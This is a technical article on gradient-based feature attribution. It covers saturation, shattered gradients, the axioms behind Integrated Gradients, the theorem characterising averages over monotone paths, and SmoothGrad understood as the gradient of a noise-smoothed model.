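# Path Methods, Noise Averaging and SmoothTaylor: Can Random Attribution Methods Be Formally Told Apart from Path Methods?

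## Attribution by gradients and the properties asked of it

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model with a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to that output. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is the score for one class, such as "gazelle". In a model that prices insurance, the features might come from a person's credit record and the output is a premium. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, hoped that attributions would help developers debug networks and help doctors see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis. The technique developed alongside image classifiers and has since been applied to language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses gradients to score the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a model reads, and Arora,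 Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, compare ways of scoring the components inside the model.

### What a gradient measures

The model is a function F that takes n numbers and returns one. Its gradient at an input is the list of partial derivatives with respect to each feature. For an image, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes these derivatives as how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. The idea comes from linear models, where people have long inspected each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. A deep network has no such coefficients, and the gradient is the closest equivalent.

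For example, the model g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂ has partial derivatives 3 + x₂ and 2x₂ + x₁, so its gradient at the input (1, 1) is (4, 3). Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by 0.04. Raising x₂ by the same amount instead increases it by 0.0301, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.03.

The slopes correctly describe small changes around (1, 1), but they don't divide the output between the features. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 5 at (1, 1), while the slopes at (1, 1) add up to 7. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value, a common variant called gradient × input, changes nothing here because both values are 1. The surplus of 2 comes from the curved terms x₂² and x₁x₂, which each add 1 to the output at (1, 1) but have slopes that add up to 2 there. Using the gradient at (0, 0) doesn't work either, because its slopes, 3 and 0, add up to 2 less than the output at (1, 1).

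A gradient can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem, usually called saturation, with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of deep networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient attributes nothing to x, even though x is the only feature and accounts for the entire rise in output.

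Real networks saturate too. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tracked the average output for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, in 200 steps from a reference image to the photograph. The output barely moved at first, changed fast over a middle stretch and then levelled off. On average, then, the output is nearly flat at the photograph being explained, and the gradients there give little information about how the output reached its final value.

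### Why a baseline

Comparing two outputs instead of measuring one slope avoids the saturation problem. We compare the input to be explained with a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame. When we call something a cause, we imagine, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. They suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text. For g, the natural baseline is (0, 0), which leaves the output's change from 0 to 5 to be divided between x₁ and x₂.

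Attributions can change with the baseline, even for the same model and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (a method that adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input) gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, since only x₂ has changed. Both answers are valid, because f is 0 at both baselines and each answer explains the rise from 0 to 1 from a different starting point.

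That defence works when somebody has a comparison in mind, which is less clear for photographs. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, object that a black image is unlike anything most image models were trained on, so an explanation relative to it may be irrelevant. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the model uses that pixel, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem with maps multiplied by pixel values, which could never highlight a black ball on a white background. Goh and colleagues suspect that no single baseline both suits every input and stays close to real data. Their method, SmoothTaylor, has no fixed baseline and averages over random points near the input.

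### Five properties

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that would show whether an attribution was right, but none they considered could separate a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or the side effects of altering the data. They instead chose properties that a sensible method ought to have and that one can check by proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) state these properties formally in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Below, x is the input, x′ the baseline, and Aᵢ(x, x′, F) the score of feature i.

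*Implementation invariance* requires equal attributions for any two networks that return the same output on every input, even if they are built differently. If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G). For example, computing g as 3x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂ or as 3x₁ + x₂(x₁ + x₂) must give the same attributions. Any method that uses only a model's outputs and true gradients satisfies this property. The older methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not, because they propagate finite differences backward through the layers instead of derivatives, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences.

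*Linearity* means that the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions:

A(x, x′, αF + βG) = αA(x, x′, F) + βA(x, x′, G).

Double a model's output and every score doubles. More usefully, one can attribute g term by term and add up the results.

*Dummy* requires a feature to score zero, Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0, if F does not vary with xᵢ anywhere. In the model 3x₁, for example, x₂ scores zero. Dummy does not justify a zero score for a saturated feature, because the model is flat in that feature at the input but steep elsewhere.

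*Completeness* ties the scores to the output. They must add up to the change from baseline:

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).

For g, the two scores must sum to 5. (With random baselines, the model's expected output over those baselines replaces F(x′).) This property gives a score a unit, so in the insurance case a score of 40 can mean 40 dollars of premium. It also rules out the saturation failure, since the only score in the one-feature example must equal 1.

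*Symmetry* requires that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ. For example, if F applies a sigmoid to x₁ + x₂, the method must give both features the same score at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

The plain gradient satisfies every property on this list except completeness. Sarpong and Commey credit it with implementation invariance and dummy, and linearity and symmetry follow from basic calculus. Gradient × input also fails completeness, as the 7 for g showed. Sarpong and Commey write that it is complete only for linear models, but this is slightly too strict. With a zero baseline, it is also complete for ReLU networks without constant terms, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output.

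For g, the properties alone determine the attribution. By linearity, each term can be attributed separately, with baseline (0, 0). The term 3x₁ ignores x₂, so dummy and completeness give (3, 0), and likewise x₂² gives (0, 1). The term x₁x₂ is symmetric and adds 1 to the output, so it gives (½, ½). The total is (3.5, 1.5), whereas the gradient is (4, 3).

The five properties do not, however, determine how to divide a term such as x₁²x₂ between its variables, because the term is not symmetric in them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a further condition, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Goh and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the axiomatic approach. They point out that a list of axioms may be incomplete, and they prefer to use measurements as well as proofs.

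### Shattered gradients

Under saturation, the gradient is accurate, but the input lies where the function is nearly flat. In deep networks, the gradient may also change sharply between nearby inputs.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, isolated the problem in networks with a single numerical input and output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and random, untrained weights. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slopes resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, they looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

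Their theorem shows that the correlation between the slopes at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, which is below a thousandth at ten layers. About half the units in a layer are active at any input, and only a quarter are active for both inputs of a typical pair. The two inputs therefore share half of their active units in each layer, so the share of common routes through the network halves with every layer added. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. With the standard rescaling of signals between layers, it falls only like 1/√L, and with a further adjustment a 100-layer network keeps a correlation of about 0.7.

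This result does not automatically carry over to a trained classifier. The proof covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. The proof also concerns a "typical pair" of inputs, which are far enough apart to switch units on and off independently, and two nearly identical photographs are not. Myana and colleagues cite the result as one reason why trained networks have irregular gradients, but the theorem does not prove this.

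Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Inception v3, a trained image classifier. They added noise to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, and moved in a straight line from the clean version to the noisy one. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel swung sharply, even relative to the largest slope in the image. This result covers one pixel in one picture, and they call their explanation a conjecture. They also leave open the possibility that the speckled maps are faithful and that scattered pixels do drive the decision.

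Still, a function with well-behaved output can have useless slopes. For example, h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line x, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges between −9 and 11 and completes a full cycle about every 0.006. The slope at any one point is therefore almost useless for estimating the overall trend. The average slope over many cycles is very nearly 1, the slope of the line.

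SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, so that the erratic part of the slopes tends to cancel while the steady part remains. This does little to fix saturation. In the flat example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 moves only 2.3 per cent of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so the averaged slope is 0.023, while the change to be explained is 1.

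### Which random method?

Path methods and noise methods address different problems. Path methods add up gradients along a route from a baseline to the input, while noise methods average gradients at random points around the input. Goh and colleagues present SmoothTaylor as a bridge between the two, but they note that the set of points it averages over "is not a path". This raises the question of whether one can prove that a method built on randomness is, or is not, equivalent to a path method.

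The term "random-path method" can refer to several constructions. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) groups methods that average over baselines, paths or perturbations, and adds a new method whose path runs through probability distributions instead of inputs. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path and samples random baselines along it, but its scores no longer add up to the full change in output.

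The name "Expected Gradients" covers two procedures. Murphy and Shrestha use it for Integrated Gradients averaged over baselines drawn from the data, which changes what the input is compared with. Arora and colleagues use it for gradients at random points on one fixed line between two given inputs, which gives an unbiased estimate of Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad uses no path, only random points around the input. Whether a formal test can tell random methods from path methods depends on which of these procedures is meant.

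## Integrating gradients along a path

The gradient at the input measures slopes only at the end of the trip from baseline to input. A path method measures them all the way along. Let γ(t) be a curve that leaves the baseline x′ at t = 0 and arrives at the input x at t = 1. At time t, feature i moves with velocity γᵢ′(t), and the output responds to that movement at the rate ∂F/∂xᵢ. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which feature i is changing the output at that moment. Adding this up over the whole trip gives the feature's score:

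Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

Economists used these integrals long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that in cost sharing, F is the cost of a joint project, x lists how much each participant demands, and each participant's score is their share of the cost.

Integrated Gradients (IG) is the path method whose path is the straight line x′ + t(x − x′). The velocity of feature i is then the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which moves outside the integral:

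IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Economists know it as the Aumann–Shapley method, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 work. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient evaluations needed at 20 to 300 per input.

The integral depends on the curve's route but not on the speed of travel, because moving twice as fast doubles the velocity and halves the time. A stretch that the curve covers forwards and then backwards cancels out, as Rodríguez-Arenas and Wengenroth (2024) note for curve integrals in general in *Smirnov-decompositions of vector fields*.

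### Why the scores add up

By the chain rule, the rates for the separate features add up to the rate at which the output changes along the curve:

Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) = d/dt F(γ(t)).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), so the scores sum to the change in output, which is completeness. By the fundamental theorem for line integrals, this holds for any path along which F has continuous slopes.

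If a path has corners, as it does when it moves the features one at a time, we can split it at the corners into smooth pieces. Each piece contributes the output at its end minus the output at its start. Because the path is continuous, each piece starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate outputs cancel and the contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).

The proof needs the curve to be piecewise smooth, or something close to it, so that integrating the velocity recovers the movement. Continuity alone isn't enough. The Cantor staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but has slope 0 at almost every t. If the single feature of the model F(x) = x followed this staircase, its score would be 0 even though the output rises by 1. Rodríguez-Arenas and Wengenroth get the same result for any curve of bounded speed, so piecewise smoothness isn't strictly necessary.

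### One total, many splits

For the running example g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3 + x₂ and the slope in x₂ is 2x₂ + x₁. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the path changes x₁ first. On the leg from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₂ stays at 0, so the slope in x₁ is 3 and the score for x₁ is 3. On the leg from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in x₂ is 2x₂ + 1, which integrates to a score of 2 for x₂.

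If x₂ moves first, the slope in x₂ is 2x₂, which integrates to 1. The slope in x₁ is then 4 because x₂ is already at 1, and it integrates to 4. On the straight line both features equal t, so the slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 3 + t and 3t, which integrate to 3.5 and 1.5.

| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| x₂ first | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Straight line | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

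Completeness requires the two scores to sum to 5 but doesn't determine how the total is split between them. The split depends on the path only because of the term x₁x₂, which adds x₂ to the slope in x₁. The score of x₁ is therefore 3 plus the integral of x₂ dx₁, and for a path that never turns back this integral is the area under the path in the unit square. Since that area can be anything from 0 to 1, the score of x₁ can be anything from 3 to 4.

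The best split isn't obvious. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The straight line gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value the whole way. Averaging the two one-at-a-time routes gives each feature ½. They generally prefer the straight line but concede that the choice in this example is somewhat subjective.

### A path along a kink

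The integral can also fail to exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Off the diagonal, the gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which feature is larger. On the diagonal, neither partial derivative exists, because raising either feature raises the output but lowering it leaves the output unchanged. The straight line from baseline to input lies entirely on the diagonal, so the gradient that IG integrates is undefined along the whole path.

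Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. The function max(x₁, x₂) qualifies because it fails to be differentiable only on the diagonal, which has no area. But completeness requires the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the path, and the stated condition doesn't guarantee this, because a path also has no area and can lie entirely on the diagonal.

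Software still returns scores in this case. The maximum equals both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Programs usually set the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so the first formula gives scores of (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 0). Both pairs add up to 1, but they are different attributions for the same function, so implementation invariance fails in practice even though its proof is sound.

The gap can be filled sensibly with (½, ½), the only scores that satisfy both symmetry and completeness. Smoothing the kink gives the same scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. They prove that the IG scores of the smoothed network converge to those of the original if almost none of the straight line lies on kinks. The diagonal breaks that condition, but softplus has slope ½ at 0 for every α, so the scores for the smoothed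 maximum are always (½, ½). Economists met the same difficulty with non-differentiable cost functions. *Cost sharing* extends the Aumann–Shapley method to cost functions that are convex or piecewise linear, and proves that on the piecewise linear ones no other mechanism satisfies the paper's five axioms.

Such ties can occur in ordinary images. For example, if a photograph has an overexposed white sky and the baseline is black, neighbouring patches of sky are identical at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the photograph. A layer that picks the larger of two neighbouring responses therefore has a tie along the whole line.

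### Are path methods the only ones?

Every path method satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness. If no other method did, checking these four properties would show whether a random method is a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy all four, but they cited a theorem from cost sharing instead of giving their own proof.

That theorem is about weighted averages of path methods rather than single paths. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proves that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods, where "additive" means that sharing two costs separately and adding the shares gives the same result as sharing the combined cost. A 1997 working paper by Friedman gives the fuller statement that an additive method satisfying the dummy axiom is a convex combination (a weighted average), possibly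 an infinite one, of methods generated by paths.

An average over paths draws the curve γ at random and takes the expected score:

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = E[Aᵢ^γ(x, x′, F)],

where Aᵢ^γ is the path method for γ. The literature calls this an ensemble of path methods, and the Shapley value, which averages over every order of moving the features one at a time, is the best-known case. Averaging preserves all four properties, but the result is usually not a path method. Suppose a coin toss decides whether x₁ or x₂ moves first. For g the expected scores are (3.5, 1.5), the same as for the straight line. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), however, they are (½, ½), and the straight line gives (⅔, ⅓). No other single path reproduces the coin toss either. A path crosses the bottom edge of the unit square a whole number of times, counting returns as negative, while the coin toss gives that edge a weight of ½. Sundararajan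 and colleagues knew that averages existed, and mention them shortly after their claim.

Reading "path methods" as "averages over paths" corrects the wording, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the argument still fails. Friedman assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. Both assumptions make sense for a shared bill, but a network's score for "gazelle" can easily fall as a pixel gets brighter, and an attribution method should be free to give that pixel a negative score.

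Some differences between the two settings are harmless. Economists put the baseline at zero, but shifting the coordinates moves any baseline there. The restriction to non-decreasing functions also matters little, given linearity. Adding a steep enough linear function makes any function with bounded slopes non-decreasing, and the linear function's scores can then be subtracted. For example, x₁x₂ − x₂ decreases in x₂ when x₁ is below 1. Adding x₂ gives x₁x₂, which never decreases on the unit square, so the scores of the original are those of x₁x₂ minus (0, 1), the scores of x₂.

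The theorem fails without the ban on negative shares. The counterexample of Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn uses a path that isn't monotone, meaning that at least one feature reverses direction on the way from baseline to input. For g, one such path goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), up to (2, 1), and back to (1, 1). Feature x₁ scores 6 on the first segment and −4 on the last, while x₂ scores 3 in between. The result is (2, 3), which adds up to 5 as it should. Like every path method, this one satisfies all four properties. But every monotone path gives x₁ at least 3, so no average over monotone paths can give it 2.

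Applying Friedman's theorem to networks without its sign condition would wrongly rule this method out. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, an AI safety organisation's post defending IG, correctly allows for averages but makes this mistake when it concludes from the four properties alone that the paths must be monotone.

### The repaired theorem

The fix is to carry over the part of the economists' assumption that the proof needs. A function F is non-decreasing from x′ to x if its output never falls along any monotone path between them. Such a path moves each feature only towards its input value, so it lowers any feature whose input value is below the baseline. Non-decreasing positivity (NDP) requires that no feature get a negative score when F is non-decreasing from x′ to x. Features can still get negative scores if F's output falls along some monotone path.

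The overshooting path violates NDP. The function x₁x₂ never decreases on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2.

A property closely related to NDP appeared in the attribution literature well before IG. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) lists "Conditional Nonnegativity" among the properties of path methods, because a function that is non-decreasing in one variable has a non-negative slope in that variable. Given linearity and dummy, NDP implies this property, even though NDP applies only when the output is non-decreasing in every feature. If F is non-decreasing in xᵢ, adding steep enough linear terms in the other features makes it non-decreasing in those too. The added terms don't change the score of feature i, so by NDP that score is non-negative.

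Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prove that, for real-analytic models (functions that equal their Taylor series near every point), an attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP if and only if it is an average over monotone paths. Implementation invariance is not a separate condition because the theorem defines attribution methods on functions rather than networks.

The distribution of paths may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on F. The theorem therefore does not cover a method that uses the model's gradients to choose its path, even though each of the method's scores comes from integrating along a path.

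For g, the theorem implies that any method with the four properties must give x₁ a score between 3 and 4, because every monotone path gives a score in that range. A method that scores x₁ outside the range therefore lacks at least one of the properties.

### Why NDP is enough

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Along a monotone path, the slope of a non-decreasing function never opposes the direction of travel, so the product inside the integral is never negative. The resulting scores are therefore non-negative, and so is their average.

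The other half starts from any method with the four properties and has to find the paths. NDP helps first by stopping small slopes from producing large scores. Suppose the input exceeds the baseline in every feature and all the slopes of F lie between −ε and ε. Then ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) + F and ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) − F are both non-decreasing, so feature i scores at least 0 in each. Its score in the linear part alone is ε(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), by dummy and completeness. Linearity then gives

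|Aᵢ(x, x′, F)| ≤ ε(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

So two models with similar slopes get similar scores, and it is safe to replace a model with a good approximation.

Next, lay a grid over the box between baseline and input. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, study this discrete version, in which participants demand whole units. Draw an edge from each grid point to its neighbour in each direction, pointing towards the input. The four properties then determine the form of the scores:

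- Linearity and dummy make the score of feature i a weighted sum of the steps that F takes along edges in direction i.
- NDP makes every weight non-negative. For any edge in direction i, one can build a non-decreasing function whose only step in that direction is a step of 1 along that edge. The score of feature i for this function is the weight of the edge.
- Completeness makes the weights balance. Changing F at one interior grid point leaves the outputs at baseline and input alone, so it must leave the total score alone, which happens only if the weights entering the point equal the weights leaving it.

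These weights describe one unit of fluid flowing from the baseline to the input. Each drop moves only in the direction of the edges, so its route is a monotone path, and the whole flow is an average of such paths. Moulin and Vohra add that, under the dummy axiom, a method determines its flow uniquely, although the same flow may split into paths in more than one way. Two procedures that draw their paths quite differently can therefore be the same attribution method.

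The coarsest grid for g has only the four corners of the unit square. If a share p of the fluid goes through (1, 0) and the rest through (0, 1), the scores are (4 − p, 1 + p). As p goes from 0 to 1, the scores move from those of the "x₂ first" path to those of the "x₁ first" path. Without NDP, p could be 2, with −1 units going through (0, 1), and the scores would be (2, 3), the same as for the overshooting path.

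As the grid becomes finer, the staircase routes approach monotone curves. These curves may have infinitely many corners, but a monotone curve between two points always has finite length, so the integral is still defined and completeness still holds. The bound on |Aᵢ| ensures that the scores also converge.

### Networks with ReLU

ReLU networks aren't real-analytic, because of their kinks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn extend the theorem to networks that alternate analytic layers with ReLU units. This class includes max and softmax layers, skip connections and leaky ReLU, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list in the later paper. The extension uses a lemma that, for any network of this kind, the box between baseline and input divides into an open region where the network is analytic and a boundary of zero volume.

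When a method satisfies the four properties on both kinds of model, its scores on analytic models determine a distribution over monotone paths. If almost every path in that distribution spends no time on the boundary, any score the method returns for the ReLU network is the average over the same distribution.

The boundary condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, so the theorem does not apply to IG in this case. The two paths that change one input at a time touch the diagonal only at their ends, so they satisfy the condition, and they give the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the paths as well as the network.

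### Paths that turn back

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn also conjecture that, without requiring NDP, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over paths of bounded length, which need not be monotone.

Without a limit, the average may not exist. One anticlockwise lap of the unit square starts and ends at (0, 0), and it moves one point of g's output from x₁ to x₂. Suppose a random path makes 2ᵏ laps with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, before going to the input. Every path has a finite score, but the expected number of laps is infinite, so there is no average score.

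The three properties don't by themselves guarantee paths of limited length. A counterexample modifies IG with two features by adding the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at the baseline to the score of x₁ and subtracting it from the score of x₂. For g this gives (4.5, 0.5). The new method is linear, and it is complete because the two changes cancel. It also satisfies dummy, since the mixed derivative is zero if F ignores either feature. But if no path is longer than L, no score can exceed L times the steepest slope. The functions sin(kx₁)sin(kx₂)/k have slopes of at most 1 in each feature, but their mixed derivative at (0, 0) is k, which exceeds any L when k is large enough. So the conjecture needs a condition that keeps scores small when slopes are small. NDP does this, but it also forces the paths to be monotone.

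A theorem from geometric measure theory looks relevant here. Suppose each score is an integral of the slope against a finite signed measure μᵢ, which is a way of weighting the points of the input space with positive or negative weights:

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dμᵢ.

Completeness then means that the vector measure (μ₁, …, μₙ) has a unit source at the baseline, a unit sink at the input and no other sources or sinks. Stanislav Smirnov proved in 1993 that a finite vector measure is a superposition of curves of bounded length exactly when its divergence, which records its sources and sinks, is a finite signed measure. Rodríguez-Arenas and Wengenroth give modern proofs of this result. The measure of a complete method meets Smirnov's condition.

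This does not prove the conjecture. The finite measure is an extra assumption, and the curves in the decomposition may begin and end anywhere, while an average over paths needs every curve to run from baseline to input. According to *A variational method for curve extraction with curvature-dependent energies* (2025), a finer version of Smirnov's decomposition splits a measure into curves of finite length and a part without sources or sinks. That part may require "elementary solenoids", generalised curves usually pictured as a thread that winds around a torus forever without closing. Neither paper on Smirnov's theorem is about attribution, and the conjecture appears to remain open.

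### What singles out the straight line

The repaired theorem leaves a large family of methods, of which IG is only one. Symmetry does not single out IG among path methods, although Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it does. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same baseline and the same input value, so a path method can follow the straight line in those cases and move x₁ first in all others without violating it. In the published 2025 version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Lerma and Lucas with this objection.

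Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units must not change the scores. For example, a temperature should get the same attribution whether the model takes it in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Whenever every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn the problem into one with baseline (0, …, 0) and input (1, …, 1), so all paths must be stretched copies of a single path between these two points. In this rescaled problem, all features have the same baseline and the same input, so symmetry applies to every pair. The only monotone path that satisfies it is the diagonal, which remains a straight line when stretched.

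This argument starts from monotone path methods, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use proportionality to single out IG among all attribution methods. Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 3), where the output is 16, proportionality gives scores of (4, 12), while moving x₁ first gives (1, 15). They prove that IG is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, completeness, NDP, affine scale invariance and proportionality.

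The term x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), whose split the basic properties leave open, is a good place to see how this works. One can write it using cubes of weighted sums:

18x₁²x₂ = 2(2x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ + 2x₂)³ − 15x₁³ + 6x₂³.

Measuring x₁ in half-units turns 2x₁ + x₂ into a sum with values 2 and 1. Proportionality then splits the 27 points of (2x₁ + x₂)³ into (18, 9). Likewise, (x₁ + 2x₂)³ gives (9, 18), and the last two cubes each depend on a single feature, which gets all the credit. Linearity gives 2(18, 9) − (9, 18) − (15, 0) + (0, 6) = (12, 6). Dividing by 18 gives (⅔, ⅓), the same as IG. Every polynomial is a combination of such powers, so the same procedure works for all of them, and the bound from NDP extends the result to analytic functions.

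Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality is more natural in dividing investment returns than in machine learning. If several people invest in a fund whose return depends only on the total invested, paying each in proportion to their investment seems fair.

Their alternative, symmetric monotonicity, applies when F never rises faster with xᵢ than G does with xⱼ anywhere in the box. Feature i's score for F, divided by its change from baseline, must then be no higher than the same ratio for feature j and G. (A feature equal to its baseline must score 0.) For analytic models, IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy, without assuming NDP. Symmetric monotonicity also implies proportionality, because a function of the features' sum has the same slope in every feature, so each must get the same score per unit of change.

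Another argument for IG starts with simple functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ask how to divide the output of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) between the two features, with baseline (0, 0). The Shapley value gives each feature half, while IG gives x₁ 100 times as much as x₂, in proportion to their exponents. They find IG's division more equitable, and prove that anyone who accepts division in proportion to the exponents for all such products must accept IG for all analytic functions, provided that the scores of a function's Taylor approximations converge to the scores of the function.

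Apollo Research wants the straight line for a different reason. Its post applies attribution to the hidden layers of a network, where a layer's activations form a vector and the choice of coordinate axes is largely arbitrary. Apollo Research argues that if one rotates the axes so that the vector points along one of them, that component should get all the credit, because the others are zero. A curved path would give credit to directions in which the vector has no component. The proof sketch relies on monotone paths, so it needs NDP as an extra premise. One commenter objected to an earlier step and doubted that completeness was worth requiring. The reply was that scores without some such constraint hardly count as attributions.

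Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists. They note that Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They suggest using the less common conditions as a guide to when IG is the right choice. For proportionality, that would be when the features are amounts of the same thing.

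## Averaging gradients over random noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs neither a baseline nor a path. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a noise size σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every feature of every copy.
3. Compute the model's gradient at each noisy copy.
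4. Average the n gradients.

With εₖ for the noise in copy k, the result is

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ).

For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. They had no correct answers to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye, although a map can look coherent without being right about the model. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and smoothing helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

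### The smoothed model

With unlimited copies, the average becomes the expected value E[∇F(x + ε)]. This is the exact gradient of a different function, the smoothed model

F_σ(x) = E[F(x + ε)],

whose value at a point is the model's average output under noise around that point. To see why, write the expected value as an integral over the noise, with p(ε) as the Gaussian density:

∇F_σ(x) = ∇ₓ ∫ F(x + ε) p(ε) dε = ∫ ∇F(x + ε) p(ε) dε = E[∇F(x + ε)].

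The derivative can move inside the integral and act on F alone because p(ε) does not depend on x. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states the result in terms of convolution, which replaces each value of a function with a weighted average of the values around it. SmoothGrad on F is the plain gradient of F_σ, which is F convolved with Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore explains F_σ rather than F, the model in use. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes adding noise to the input as one way to build a "smooth surrogate" for a network.

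Moving the derivative inside the average requires conditions on F. Sarpong and Commey assume that F is locally integrable and that its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, but these conditions are too weak if F can jump. For example, a step function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0. But the smoothed step rises gradually, and with σ = 0.5 its slope at the jump is about 0.8. A decision tree is made of such steps, so SmoothGrad would give every feature a score of zero. ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, so the identity holds for them.

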